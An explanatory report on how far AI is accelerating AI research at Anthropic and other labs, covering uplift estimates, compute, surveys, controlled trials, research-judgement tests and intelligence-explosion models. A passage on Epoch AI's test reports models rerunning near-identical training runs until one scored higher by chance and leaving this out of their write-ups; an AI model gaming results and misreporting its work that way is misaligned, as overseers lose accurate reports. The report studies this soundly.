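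Cotra then treats labour and experiment compute as equally important, so methods improve at a rate proportional to the square root of each. With experiment compute unchanged, labour must rise by a factor equal to the square of the speed-up in methods, which gives an uplift of between 4 and 9.

Finally, she accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, and the human workforce is growing no faster than before, so the uplift from AI has to keep rising to maintain the new pace. Suppose, as an invented example, that research input had to grow 1.6-fold a year to sustain the old pace, and that methods have now been improving 2.5 times as fast for six months. The company has used up fifteen months' worth of ideas in that time, while ordinary growth has supplied six months' worth of extra input. AI must make up the other nine months, a factor of 1.6^0.75,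 or about 1.4. Squaring that factor for labour, as before, roughly doubles the uplift needed, from about 6 to about 13.

Cotra guesses about 10, though she says a much higher or lower number is plausible. She doubts that Anthropic could have gained as much by hiring more people, no matter how many.

The second step depends heavily on the weight given to labour. With Greenblatt's usual exponent of 0.55, the range of 4 to 9 becomes about 3.5 to 7.4. With 0.7, which he also finds somewhat plausible, it falls to 2.7 to 4.8, and with 0.3 it rises to 10 to 39. These numbers are less certain than the general conclusion that if faster researchers alone double the pace, their uplift must be well above 2.

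Someone who finds a tenfold uplift implausible has a reason to think that progress has not doubled, or that something besides faster researchers helped double it.

### Tadepalli's reply about experiment compute

Tadepalli thinks the missing factor is experiment compute, the computing power that Anthropic uses for experiments. In his earlier explainer of METR's report, he assumed, as Cotra did in her article, that experiment compute had stayed on trend. METR's finding about training compute does not rule out faster growth in experiment compute. If experiment compute were twice its trend level, Greenblatt's formula implies that methods would improve 2^0.45, or about 1.37, times as fast, and models overall about 1.24 times as fast, without any extra help from AI.

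He also argues that a sensible company would have increased its research compute. When researchers can set up many more experiments, the computers that run them become more valuable, and without more computers the researchers would be left waiting. Tadepalli (2026) makes a longer version of the argument in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* and concludes that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration once the growth in compute is counted separately.

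The calculation is short. Suppose AI makes researchers *K* times as fast, and extra computing power costs the same per unit however much the company uses. The company then does best by using *K* times as much experiment compute too, and the pace at which methods improve rises by

*K*^0.55 × *K*^0.45 = *K*

Dividing the credit by the exponents attributes 55% to AI and 45% to compute. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), a machine-written summary, Tadepalli applies this split to METR's 80%. This attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to compute, and leaves 20% unexplained.

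The table applies Greenblatt's formula to METR's full range. It shows the labour uplift needed for each overall pace under different assumptions about experiment compute. It does not account for ideas getting harder to find.

| Overall pace, relative to before | Uplift needed if experiment compute is on trend | If it is twice the trend | If it rises in step with uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
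| 1.4 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 5.3 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 12.4 | 7.1 | 4.0 |

If Anthropic had expanded its experiment compute as Tadepalli expects, an uplift of 2.5 would have been enough to double the pace, which is less than half the uplift the formula requires without that expansion.

The assumption most open to challenge is that the cost of compute is constant. Anthropic has to buy scarce chips or take them from training and paying customers, and each further batch may cost more than the last. According to Barlark, Tadepalli acknowledges this and calculates that AI would get 80% of the credit only if the cost of an additional unit of compute rose about 2.5 times with every doubling. In that case, Anthropic would have made less than a third of the adjustment that is ideal when costs are constant. Tadepalli would be "shocked" if the companies adjusted that slowly, since he expects them to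 reconsider their compute allocation every month.

We cannot yet tell from public data who is right. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, Epoch AI) reports that Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure reached almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That is close to $40 billion a year, up from $433 million in 2023. Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI's. Tadepalli's argument requires compute for experiments to have grown faster after October 2025 than before. The spending total doesn't establish this, because it includes much more than experiments and the fourfold growth may simply continue Anthropic's earlier trend.

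Part of this disagreement is about what "due to AI" means. If Anthropic bought the extra machines because AI had made its researchers faster, METR could reasonably credit both the uplift and the extra compute to AI, since neither would have happened without it. Tadepalli allows that METR may have meant this. Predicting next year still requires separating the two, because better models could raise labour uplift again within months, whereas further above-trend growth in compute requires chips, power and money. If extra compute caused much of the recent acceleration, that acceleration will be harder to repeat.

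### What a sevenfold uplift would be worth

Tadepalli also doubts that uplifts of 7 or 10 are real. In his explainer he had used an uplift of 7, enough to account for an AI-driven speed-up of about 1.6. He later calculated that, to keep that uplift, a company should be willing to give up 98% of its researchers or 91% of its experiment compute.

His figures match a rule in which a team's output grows with the square root of its size, because people duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate. Under that rule, making everyone seven times as fast has the same effect as having 49 times as many people. A company with the AI could therefore keep only one in 49 of its researchers, about 2%, and do as well as it would with the full staff and no AI. The sevenfold speedup multiplies progress by 7^0.55, or about 2.9, and losing about 91% of the company's experiment compute would cancel that gain.

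The same arithmetic gives the price of other uplifts.

| Labour uplift | Share of researchers worth giving up | Share of experiment compute worth giving up |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 41% | 27% |
| 2 | 75% | 57% |
| 4 | 94% | 82% |
| 7 | 98% | 91% |
| 12 | 99% | 95% |

Tadepalli suspects that most Anthropic researchers would reject the trade at 7. OpenAI has asked its own researchers a similar question, and he reports that the median researcher there would give up 40% of headcount, or 30% of the team's compute, to use frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2. Under his assumptions, both answers imply an uplift of about 1.3, which would speed up overall progress by only 10–12%. Their agreement is mildly reassuring, since respondents are unlikely to have done the conversion in their heads.

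But the 1.3 and the 7 have different baselines. OpenAI's researchers compared the newest AI with GPT-5.2, a model from late 2025 that was already useful for programming, whereas the sevenfold uplift is relative to having no AI. If GPT-5.2 alone made them 1.5 times as fast, their full uplift would be about 2. It would reach 7 only if GPT-5.2 alone made them more than 5 times as fast, so the different baselines explain some of the gap but probably not most of it.

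The square-root rule doesn't explain the gap either. If output rose in direct proportion to headcount, a sevenfold uplift would still be worth 86% of the researchers, and OpenAI's 40% would imply an uplift of about 1.7. A better defence of the sevenfold figure is that nobody has run a frontier laboratory with a fiftieth of its staff, so people's reactions to that idea may be poor evidence of how fast they are working. Their answers about smaller trades are more informative, and OpenAI's respondents were free to offer more than 40%.

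Tadepalli expects the true uplift to be somewhat above 1.3. If it were 1.3, the overall pace would have doubled only if Anthropic's experiment compute were five to six times its trend level. Compute at twice the trend level would have multiplied the pace by about 1.4, which is what METR found when it included all developers' models. Anyone who accepts an uplift as low as 1.3 should therefore doubt that the pace has doubled, or believe that Anthropic benefits much more from AI than OpenAI does.

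### What staff report about themselves

The highest figures come from Anthropic's employees, who used emoji reactions in informal Slack polls to show how much the best internal model sped up their own work. The average in October 2026 was a factor of about 12. Cotra finds it striking that this is so close to the factor of 10 she had estimated from the pace of progress. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

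METR has good reason to be cautious, since people who like the tools may be more willing to vote, and a few very high answers can pull up an average. According to a forum comment by wunan, an earlier Anthropic report gave a median self-reported uplift of 2 among heavy users and a mean above 3. Tadepalli suspects the wording matters too, since someone who would say "12 times as productive" might hesitate to say "1,100% more productive".

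He gives his own review of METR's report as an example. He wrote it in eight hours and thinks it would have taken a full working week without AI, which is a fivefold speed-up. But this was a short stretch of work that suited AI unusually well, and he would still be tempted to answer 5 if asked how much AI speeds up his work in general.

Formal surveys can have similar problems. When Anthropic argued in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research, it relied partly on a survey of its own staff. In a review published in May, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but thought the survey provided little evidence for that conclusion. METR criticised the small sample, the framing of the questions and the coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a no. Unlike the Slack polls, this survey supported a cautious view of AI's abilities,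 so METR has not doubted only the self-reports that make AI look more capable.

Code output is easier to measure than uplift. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they did between 2021 and 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain, because it measures quantity, not quality. But according to Kwa, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, every standard economic model he tried gives researchers an uplift above 2 from coding agents alone. As a rough illustration, if coding has a weight of one-third in a researcher's output, eight times the code with everything else unchanged multiplies output by 8^(1/3) = 2.

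Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with him, and his result depends on a strong assumption about quality. AI can produce long-winded code, and people may merge tools and tests they would never have bothered to write by hand. His result is best read as evidence that an uplift of 2 is quite believable.

### What controlled trials have found

METR's trials don't rely on people's impressions. In the first, in early 2025, 16 experienced developers from major open-source projects worked on 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, with AI allowed on some and forbidden on others. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers thought it had made them faster (METR, 2025). The models used are now far out of date, but the trial still shows that skilled people can be wrong even about whether AI is speeding them up.

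METR tried again with newer models, but by early 2026, 30% to 50% of developers said they were holding back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. As a result, the study left out the tasks that AI would have sped up most. It also largely lacked the most enthusiastic AI users. METR (2026) concluded that its estimate of the speedup was probably a lower bound and that the method would become less reliable as AI improved.

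The next study avoided this problem by giving everyone the same task and having everyone work with AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026), Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned participants to use Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that further trains an existing model, as much as possible. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in the full eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up (8 / 4.4).

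This is the cleanest recent measurement because it relies on results rather than opinions, but its scope is narrow. METR describes the work as a pilot and published it as a research note, which gets less review than its main research. Speeding up a script also suits AI best, since a timer immediately shows whether each change helped. The study counted only active working time, which leaves out most of the waiting that slows real research. The 1.8 figure is therefore a labour uplift, and the pace of progress would rise by less.

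Most importantly, the 1.8 is Fable 5's speedup over Opus 4.6. If Opus 4.6 already doubled people's speed on such a task, Fable 5 would make them 3.6 times as fast as they would be without AI. Much of the apparent conflict among uplift figures comes from using different baselines.

| Evidence | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| METR's developer trial, early 2025 | No AI | Tasks took 19% longer |
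| Kwa's reading of Anthropic's code output, spring 2026 | 2021–24 | Uplift above 2 |
| Anthropic's Slack polls, October 2026 | No AI | Uplift of about 12 |
| OpenAI's survey, autumn 2026 | GPT-5.2 | Uplift of about 1.3 |
| METR's fixed-task pilot, November 2026 | Opus 4.6 | Uplift of 1.8 |

In OpenAI's survey and METR's pilot, the gain from the latest models over models less than a year old was 1.3x and 1.8x, respectively. Over a shorter period, from April to October, self-reported uplift in polls at Anthropic tripled from 4x to 12x. Some difference is expected, because Anthropic's internal models are stronger than the ones it sells and its staff have learned to use them. Even so, the comparison suggests that the polls overstate both the level of uplift and how fast it is growing. Forecasts that extrapolate from staff reports therefore need to discount the growth rate as well as the starting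 level.

An uplift between 2 and 5 at Anthropic would fit most of this evidence. The upper half of that range, combined with above-trend experiment compute, is compatible with a doubled pace. The lower end fits better with METR's figure of 1.4. An uplift of 10 or more would require the staff's impressions to be nearly right, and participants' impressions were not in METR's 2025 trial.

### OpenAI and Google

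No outside group has published an assessment like METR's for OpenAI or Google DeepMind, so comparisons rely on what those companies report. OpenAI has announced an automated research intern, yet its median researcher considers the past year's improvement in AI worth less than half the company's staff. Both can be true because, even with the intern, people still have to decide what is worth doing and wait for the results.

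The research automation results that Tadepalli likens to OpenAI's come from Google's safety report for its Gemini 4 models. His point about Google DeepMind's recovery depends on how far behind it was six months before he wrote, when its leading public model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, was much weaker than Claude Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5 Pro.

The apparent gap between the companies is weak evidence that AI helps one of them much more than the others. The three companies asked different questions, and the highest figure came from an informal Slack poll, the least reliable of the methods. If OpenAI ran the same poll, it might well get a figure far above 1.3. Anthropic may still be ahead, perhaps because it has stronger internal models or reorganised its work around them sooner. The gap is also weak evidence against METR, which did not base its central estimate on the polls.

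### Data that would narrow the range

The most useful data would be Anthropic's quarterly compute for experiments since 2024, counted separately from compute for training and serving customers. If experiment compute stayed on trend while progress doubled, Greenblatt's usual figures would strongly suggest an uplift of at least 5. If it reached two or three times the trend, an uplift of 2 or 3 would be enough to explain the same progress. Anthropic has proposed that AI companies publish how they allocate compute and has released a snapshot of its own allocation, but establishing the trend also requires figures for earlier quarters.

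Anthropic could also ask a random sample of its researchers OpenAI's question, which is what share of their colleagues or compute they would give up to keep their current AI. It would help to ask twice, comparing their current AI once with no AI and once with a model from before October 2025. Answers near 98% would remove Tadepalli's main reason for disbelief, while answers near 40% would make a tenfold uplift very hard to defend.

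METR could extend its pilot to more people, older models and less convenient tasks. A task where each experiment takes a day to run and participants must choose which experiments get computing power would be much more informative about research than a script they can time in minutes. If the newer model's advantage shrank from 1.8 to almost nothing on such a task, that would explain how staff could feel many times faster while the company's progress rose much less.

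The next few models will test whether the doubling holds. METR's estimate covers only about a year of faster progress, though newer models have so far made a lasting change look more likely than a one-off jump. If the index keeps rising at nearly twice the old rate through the first half of 2027, a slow baseline or a lucky release will no longer plausibly explain it. Measuring OpenAI and Google DeepMind the same way, with unreleased models dated from when staff could first use them, would show whether the acceleration is limited to Anthropic.

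## Whether AI can do the parts of research that people still do

AI agents can now do almost all the engineering in an AI research project. In tests during 2026, they were much worse at designing worthwhile experiments and recognising when an approach had failed. If AI does not get better at these tasks, companies could still need human researchers for years after AI takes over the coding.

### The steps of a research project

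Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO) is a recent training method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. To develop something like it, a researcher first decides that the problem is worth months of work. She designs experiments, choosing the models, the data and the methods to compare. Someone writes the code and keeps it running. She then judges whether any improvement is real or due to chance, and decides whether to enlarge the experiment, change the method or drop it.

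| Step | What AI did in the 2026 tests |
|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Little evidence, because people usually set the question |
| Designing the experiment | Proposed sensible hypotheses, but often tested them on small or artificial data |
| Writing and running code | Did nearly all of it without help |
| Judging the result | Found real flaws, but gave serious and minor ones similar weight |
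| Deciding what to do next | Made steady progress when a score guided it, but otherwise rarely abandoned a failing approach |

Coding is the least disputed step. Clark notes that people increasingly use AI to write the tests and check the code too. Researchers interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) expected AI to automate engineering more easily than coming up with ideas. Epoch AI has since divided the work into over sixty tasks and rated how far current AI automates each, from 0 to 5.

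### Why judgement could hold up the rest

According to Kwa's formula, researchers work ten times as fast when AI does 90% of their tasks, and better AI coding cannot increase that speedup while people still do the other 10%.

Poor judgement also wastes computing power. Suppose, for illustration, that one in five of a good researcher's experiments produces something useful, but only one in twenty of an AI's does. The AI then needs four times as much computing power to get the same results, however quickly it writes the code. A company can just run more experiments if each costs a few dollars, but it will want a person to choose them if each ties up thousands of chips for weeks.

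Whether AI can do a research task also depends partly on how easily the work can be checked. A program passes or fails its tests, and software can verify every line of a formal proof. AI can use such checks to correct its own mistakes, and its developers can use them to reward success in reinforcement learning. But finding out whether a research direction was good may take months, and experts may still disagree afterwards. Epoch AI warns that the recent acceleration it found was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where checking is automatic, and may not extend to other work.

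Forecasters who extrapolate research taste assume that it rises with general capability. Developers might also find a way to train it directly, since an AI that could reliably tell good research from bad could score another AI's attempts. Mowshowitz reads METR's assessment of Anthropic as finding no clear bottleneck that would stop research from speeding up further, though Anthropic redacted much of the relevant analysis.

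### Two tests of whole research projects

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that works on tables of data is given data unlike what it was built for. The answers were not on the web or in the agents' training data.

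The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. They had six days, access to AI reviewers, $3,000 for model usage and separate funds for experiments. Each paper's original authors then graded the result as they would a conference submission. They gave one result 2 out of 6, a "reject", and the other 1 out of 6, a "strong reject".

The agents did the engineering without help, apart from one software bug that people had to fix. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired failing machines. Nine of eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. The agents' first hypotheses also resembled the authors' own.

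The agents were weaker at pursuing those hypotheses. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other rejected six approaches within 14 hours, mostly using artificial data, and spent the rest of its time arguing that no good detector of this kind existed. The agents' own AI reviewer never accepted a draft. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

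Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software. The model used some real-world data but otherwise failed in much the same way, so the result was not specific to one model. But the study tested only one generation of models on two questions. The graders knew that AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approach. The paper also discloses that some of the study's core team, which includes Kapoor and Narayanan, are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence. These biases could explain a borderline rejection, but they are a less convincing explanation for scores this low.

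Better software or training might prevent some of the agents' failures, such as exceeding page limits and losing track of time. Kirgis and colleagues also cite an Epoch AI finding that leading models did not improve at a complex board game even after 30 attempts, but Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* reports that three models from autumn 2026, including Claude Fable 5.2, improved substantially over ten games. Learning from repeated games is easier than knowing when to abandon a research project, but this progress is a good reason not to assume that all the failures are permanent.

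Epoch AI's own research test had a numerical result, so it depended less on the graders' opinions. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one, and gave each model 3,000 GPU-hours. They compared the models' gains with those of SDPO, a method neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous count, and 15% after Owen and Bye corrected for the fact that it slowed training and excluded gains from outside the task's scope. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

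Even Sol's small gain seemed to come from methods it already knew. Both models reran nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, although their reasoning showed that they recognised this would inflate the results. Fable 5's write-up barely mentioned the reruns, and Sol's left them out. Kirgis and colleagues found no comparable cheating, and their agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence contradicted them. A numerical target makes research easier to check, but AI can game the target, so people then have to check each result.

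SDPO is a high standard because it worked well enough to publish, which many human ideas don't. Kirgis and colleagues also note that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, so its score may be unrepresentative. Owen and Bye say recent models score far better than those of a year ago would have, which suggests the low scores partly reflect the generation of models tested.

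They also tried two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding SDPO, while Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up. Neither matched the original, so better ideas alone would not have been enough for these models.

The newest models still fall short on ordinary work, too. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, including the two that lead its capabilities index.

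### Telling good research from bad

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests one part of research judgement on its own by having a model pick which of two proposals experienced researchers preferred. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, which were for AI safety research. The researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals on which researchers were strongly confident and gave scores at least two points apart on a five-point scale.

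Claude Fable 5 did best, agreeing with the researchers 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that other human researchers would agree 77% of the time. Guessing on 92 pairs would give an expected score of 50%, with a standard error of about 5 points, so Fable 5 scored only about two standard errors above chance. The best score among many models is also more likely to be partly luck.

People find this hard too. Before the discussions and the filtering for confidence, estimated agreement between researchers was only 53%. The 77% therefore applies to clear cases, where people were already confident, and is weak evidence of how well they choose between two promising projects. A commenter on the *TASTE* post on the forum LessWrong calculated that researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that Fable 5 had little chance to think and could not search the web.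 The test may measure first impressions more than considered judgement.

Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap. Fable 5 scored 69% on 74 pairs in which the two proposals addressed different questions. When both addressed the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how directly each proposal answered it. But Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both among the leading models on general tests of AI agents, scored near chance.

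Those two scores suggest that research judgement does not automatically keep up with general ability, but they are weak evidence of a lasting limit. Each has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the test could easily miss an improvement from 55% to 65%.

METR's update of 20 November 2026 gives some evidence of improvement. Kinniment and colleagues tested models on tasks that require judgement, in addition to the long programming tasks used to estimate the new time horizons. In one of the judgement tasks, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score. In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did.

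METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but Newsroom America reports that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. An evaluation could apparently meet the bar without being useful to METR. The change suggests that models are getting better at a kind of work that is hard to check, which makes a fixed limit less plausible. But two verbal ratings a year apart cannot show when AI will match a good researcher, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

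### Research with a clear score

AI did much better on safety problems that people had already turned into measurements. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling the truth), in small open models. For each behaviour, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier papers, proposed training methods, and tested each one with about 30 minutes of training. Every attempt got an automatic score, and the agents could build on each other's results.

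For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten problems. They had up to eight hours to develop their methods. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven problems, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to do so. Anthropic reports that on deception, the AI closed 85% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one, while the human researchers closed 20%. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

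The comparison was uneven because the human researchers could not test or revise their ideas, while the AI's result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. On three of the seven problems, no human idea both improved safety and passed the check on the model's general abilities. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the results as evidence that AI can find promising methods on a scale that people cannot match, and people can then refine them, rather than as a direct comparison.

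This is the kind of research where judgement matters least, because testing a bad idea takes half an hour on one chip. An agent also cost about $4 an hour in model use, while the team paid its human researchers $150 an hour. Anthropic had found something similar in an earlier test, in which agents looked for ways to train a strong model under a weaker model's supervision. They closed 97% of the gap to a model trained on correct answers, for about $18,000.

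People still chose the measurements. The agents found good solutions to the problem as people had specified it, but the specification missed a side effect that a developer might care about. All ten winning methods made the model worse at following instructions, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. The automatic check allowed this because it could not reliably detect drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points.

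Chen and colleagues also ran a test closer to a company's real work, in which Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised that version's score on an alignment audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full training. This makes it less likely that the main result holds only for small models, although Sonnet 5 again had a score to work toward.

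The case for early automation is therefore stronger if most AI progress comes from improving scores on known measurements. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much of frontier development is this kind of work and how much needs open-ended research. If most of it is improving scores, AI could take over most of the work even if it still couldn't write a good paper on an open question.

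### What the mathematical proofs show

AI solved several famous open problems in 2026, and in November it helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, along with a version for the proof-checking program Lean. The conjecture concerns how closely computers can approximate the answers to hard problems. Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction.

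These proofs are strong evidence that AI can have original ideas. They make it much harder to argue, as Toby Ord did in July, that models have not shown the creativity that advanced AI might require. The proofs also required a kind of judgement. A partial proof can't be scored reliably, so the AI had to pursue promising approaches and abandon bad ones before it was clear whether any would work.

But people had already chosen the questions, and mathematicians had no doubt that the answers would matter. Attempting a proof also requires no experiment, so a failed attempt wastes only the computing power used for reasoning. In AI research, testing an idea that fails can use up a large training run, and people may not know why a successful run worked.

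A company can partly check a new training method by trying it and measuring the resulting model. This is slow, noisy and expensive, but developers can still learn from it. It is harder to check whether an evaluation measures the right thing, or whether a safety method will still work on a much stronger model. The proofs therefore give more reason to expect AI to invent training methods soon than to run a whole research programme. Even on training methods, Sol and Fable 5 did poorly in Epoch AI's test, where each experiment used up part of a limited budget.

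### Results that would move each side

Sceptics should change their minds if AI agents repeatedly write papers on unpublished questions and experts accept them without knowing which papers came from AI. One acceptance would not be enough, because it could be luck. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. If experts accepted AI papers on half of ten or twenty questions, with every attempt reported, the result would be hard to explain as luck. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test more papers and newer models.

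People who expect automation in 2027 should become more doubtful if models keep improving on the capabilities indexes through mid-2027 but still score near 60% on a larger version of *TASTE*. About 400 pairs would reduce the margin of error to 5 points. They should also become more doubtful if new models again achieve only about 15% of the gain from a human training method they have not seen. Owen and Bye plan to repeat and expand their test. A jump to 80% or more of the gain on several unseen methods would support the early dates, particularly if people did not have to discard inflated results first.

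AI companies could test AI's research judgement more directly by letting AI choose a random half of their medium-sized experiments, letting their best researchers choose the other half, and comparing how much each half improved their models per unit of compute. If the AI's choices did as well, research judgement would no longer be a strong reason to expect a delay. If they did half as well, a company without human researchers would need about twice as much experiment compute to make the same progress.

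## Whether automated AI research would lead quickly to AGI

Some forecasters expect AI to outdo top experts at almost every cognitive task within months of being able to do all of AI research. Others expect that to take years or decades. Their forecasts depend on whether faster research keeps speeding up further research, and on whether an AI that excels at improving AI could quickly learn other kinds of work.

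### How improvements could compound

Better AI speeds up the research that produces still better AI. After METR's assessment of Anthropic, Cotra wrote that if this acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

A short calculation can produce a date that early. METR estimated that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled in a year. If the same amount of progress always doubles the pace again, the next doubling would take six months, because AI is now improving twice as fast, and later ones would take three months, six weeks and so on. All of these doublings, however many there are, would fit into twelve months. But one doubling is very little evidence that every doubling takes the same amount of progress.

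Tom Davidson's toy model also gives about a year, but it applies only if better software alone can keep progress accelerating, which Lifland and colleagues call a "software-only singularity". If someone gives that condition a 50% chance, the model can support at most a 50% chance of superintelligence on this schedule.

In Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), Davidson expects an intelligence explosion to start when AI contributes about as much to research as people do. AI and people are good at different things, so he guesses that together they might make ten times as much progress as people alone.

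### When growth speeds up and when it fades

Progress keeps accelerating only if each improvement adds more research capacity than the next one requires. The table assumes that AI does all the research, that each doubling of software efficiency doubles the speed of research, and that the first doubling takes four months. The rows differ only in how much harder each doubling is than the one before.

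| Research needed for each doubling, relative to the last | Time for 5 doublings (32-fold) | Time for 10 doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 13 months | 18 months |
| 2 times | 20 months | 40 months |
| 2.5 times | 33 months | 11 years |

In the top row, each time research speed doubles, the next doubling needs only 1.6 times as much work, so it takes 20% less time. Under the formula, research speed becomes infinite after 20 months. In the bottom row, each doubling takes 25% longer than the last, so progress keeps slowing. Researchers summarise this difference with *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when research input doubles. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. *r* is about 1.5 in the top row and about 0.75 in the bottom row.

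Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no strong diminishing returns at Anthropic. This slightly supports the view that automated AI research would lead quickly to AGI, but Anthropic's computing power was also growing, so the finding does not show what would happen with a fixed supply of chips.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) argues that models borrowed from economics make growth towards infinity look too easy because they neglect the time each pass through the feedback loop takes, which Ord calls the generation time. Growth can shoot up to infinity only if that time rapidly approaches zero. For example, if every doubling in the top row needed a new training run of at least two months, ten doublings would take 24 months instead of 18, and growth would settle into an ordinary exponential.

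Ord also describes growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity at a finite date. His result is a good reason to distrust projections that do reach infinity, but a weaker reason to expect a slow transition, because a thousandfold improvement in two years would be finite and still extraordinary.

### Experiment compute

The table doesn't account for the chips needed to test ideas. By Greenblatt's formula, doubling research labour while experiment compute stays fixed speeds up research by only 1.46 times. If the table included this limit, each doubling in the top row would take about 9% longer than the last instead of 20% less time, and ten doublings would take about five years. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives compute an even larger weight, about two-thirds. That weight cuts the effective returns to research to roughly a third, which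 is too low for progress to accelerate.

Research could also be fast even if compute limits its speed. The rival formula in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* caps research at about 30 times the present pace. At that limit, a company would make ten years' worth of software progress in four months.

More efficient methods also let the same chips run more experiments. This helps less if the best ideas work only in large models. In Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), James Tillman and Davidson discuss the transformer and mixture of experts (a design that uses only part of a model for each input), both of which help only at large scale. Automated researchers with little compute for experiments could miss ideas like these.

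Davidson concedes that this problem "could very plausibly block a software intelligence explosion". If holding training compute constant would halve the speed of algorithmic progress, it would also halve *r*, which would move someone from the top row of the table to the bottom one.

The sooner AI takes over research, the worse the compute shortage would be, because companies would have had less time to build computers for it to use. In METR's simple model, compute per worker (counting both people and AI coders) is much lower than today if automation comes around 2030, but about the same as today if it comes around 2035.

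Companies could measure much of this. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and testing how much past software progress came from better data. But outsiders can't run these tests at a large enough scale, and Tillman and Davidson argue for making more of the companies' data public.

### Chips, power and money

If better software is not enough, AI could still speed up its own development by designing better chips, and later by helping to build more chip factories and power stations. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three types of intelligence explosion*, think these feedback loops could also become very fast. The loops would start more gradually, since someone has to build and power the new equipment before it can help with research.

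METR and the AI Futures Project already expect growth in the supply of computing power to slow. METR's model has the supply growing 2.6-fold a year until 2029, about twofold in 2030, and more slowly after that.

Money could become scarce sooner. The Nasdaq Composite, an American share index dominated by technology companies, fell 5.5% on 5 November 2026 (The Next Web, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...*, 2026). Reuters reported that investors were worried about financing, the returns on AI spending and political resistance to data centres (*Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*, 2026).

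A fall in share prices makes new data centres more expensive to finance, but existing ones can keep running. If AI takes over research in 2027, it will mostly use chips that companies have already bought or ordered. The fall therefore matters more if automation comes around 2030, or if the software loop would stall without new chips. A company with a working automated researcher might also be able to raise money easily despite the fall.

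### Data for the rest of the economy

An AI that can do all of AI research may still be poor at running a factory or negotiating a contract. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that AI gets good at what it can practise, and that AI companies lack the data to let it practise most jobs. Coding is an exception because the code on the internet is the work itself. For most other jobs, the internet has only descriptions and advice, and he compares training on these to training a chess program on commentary instead of games.

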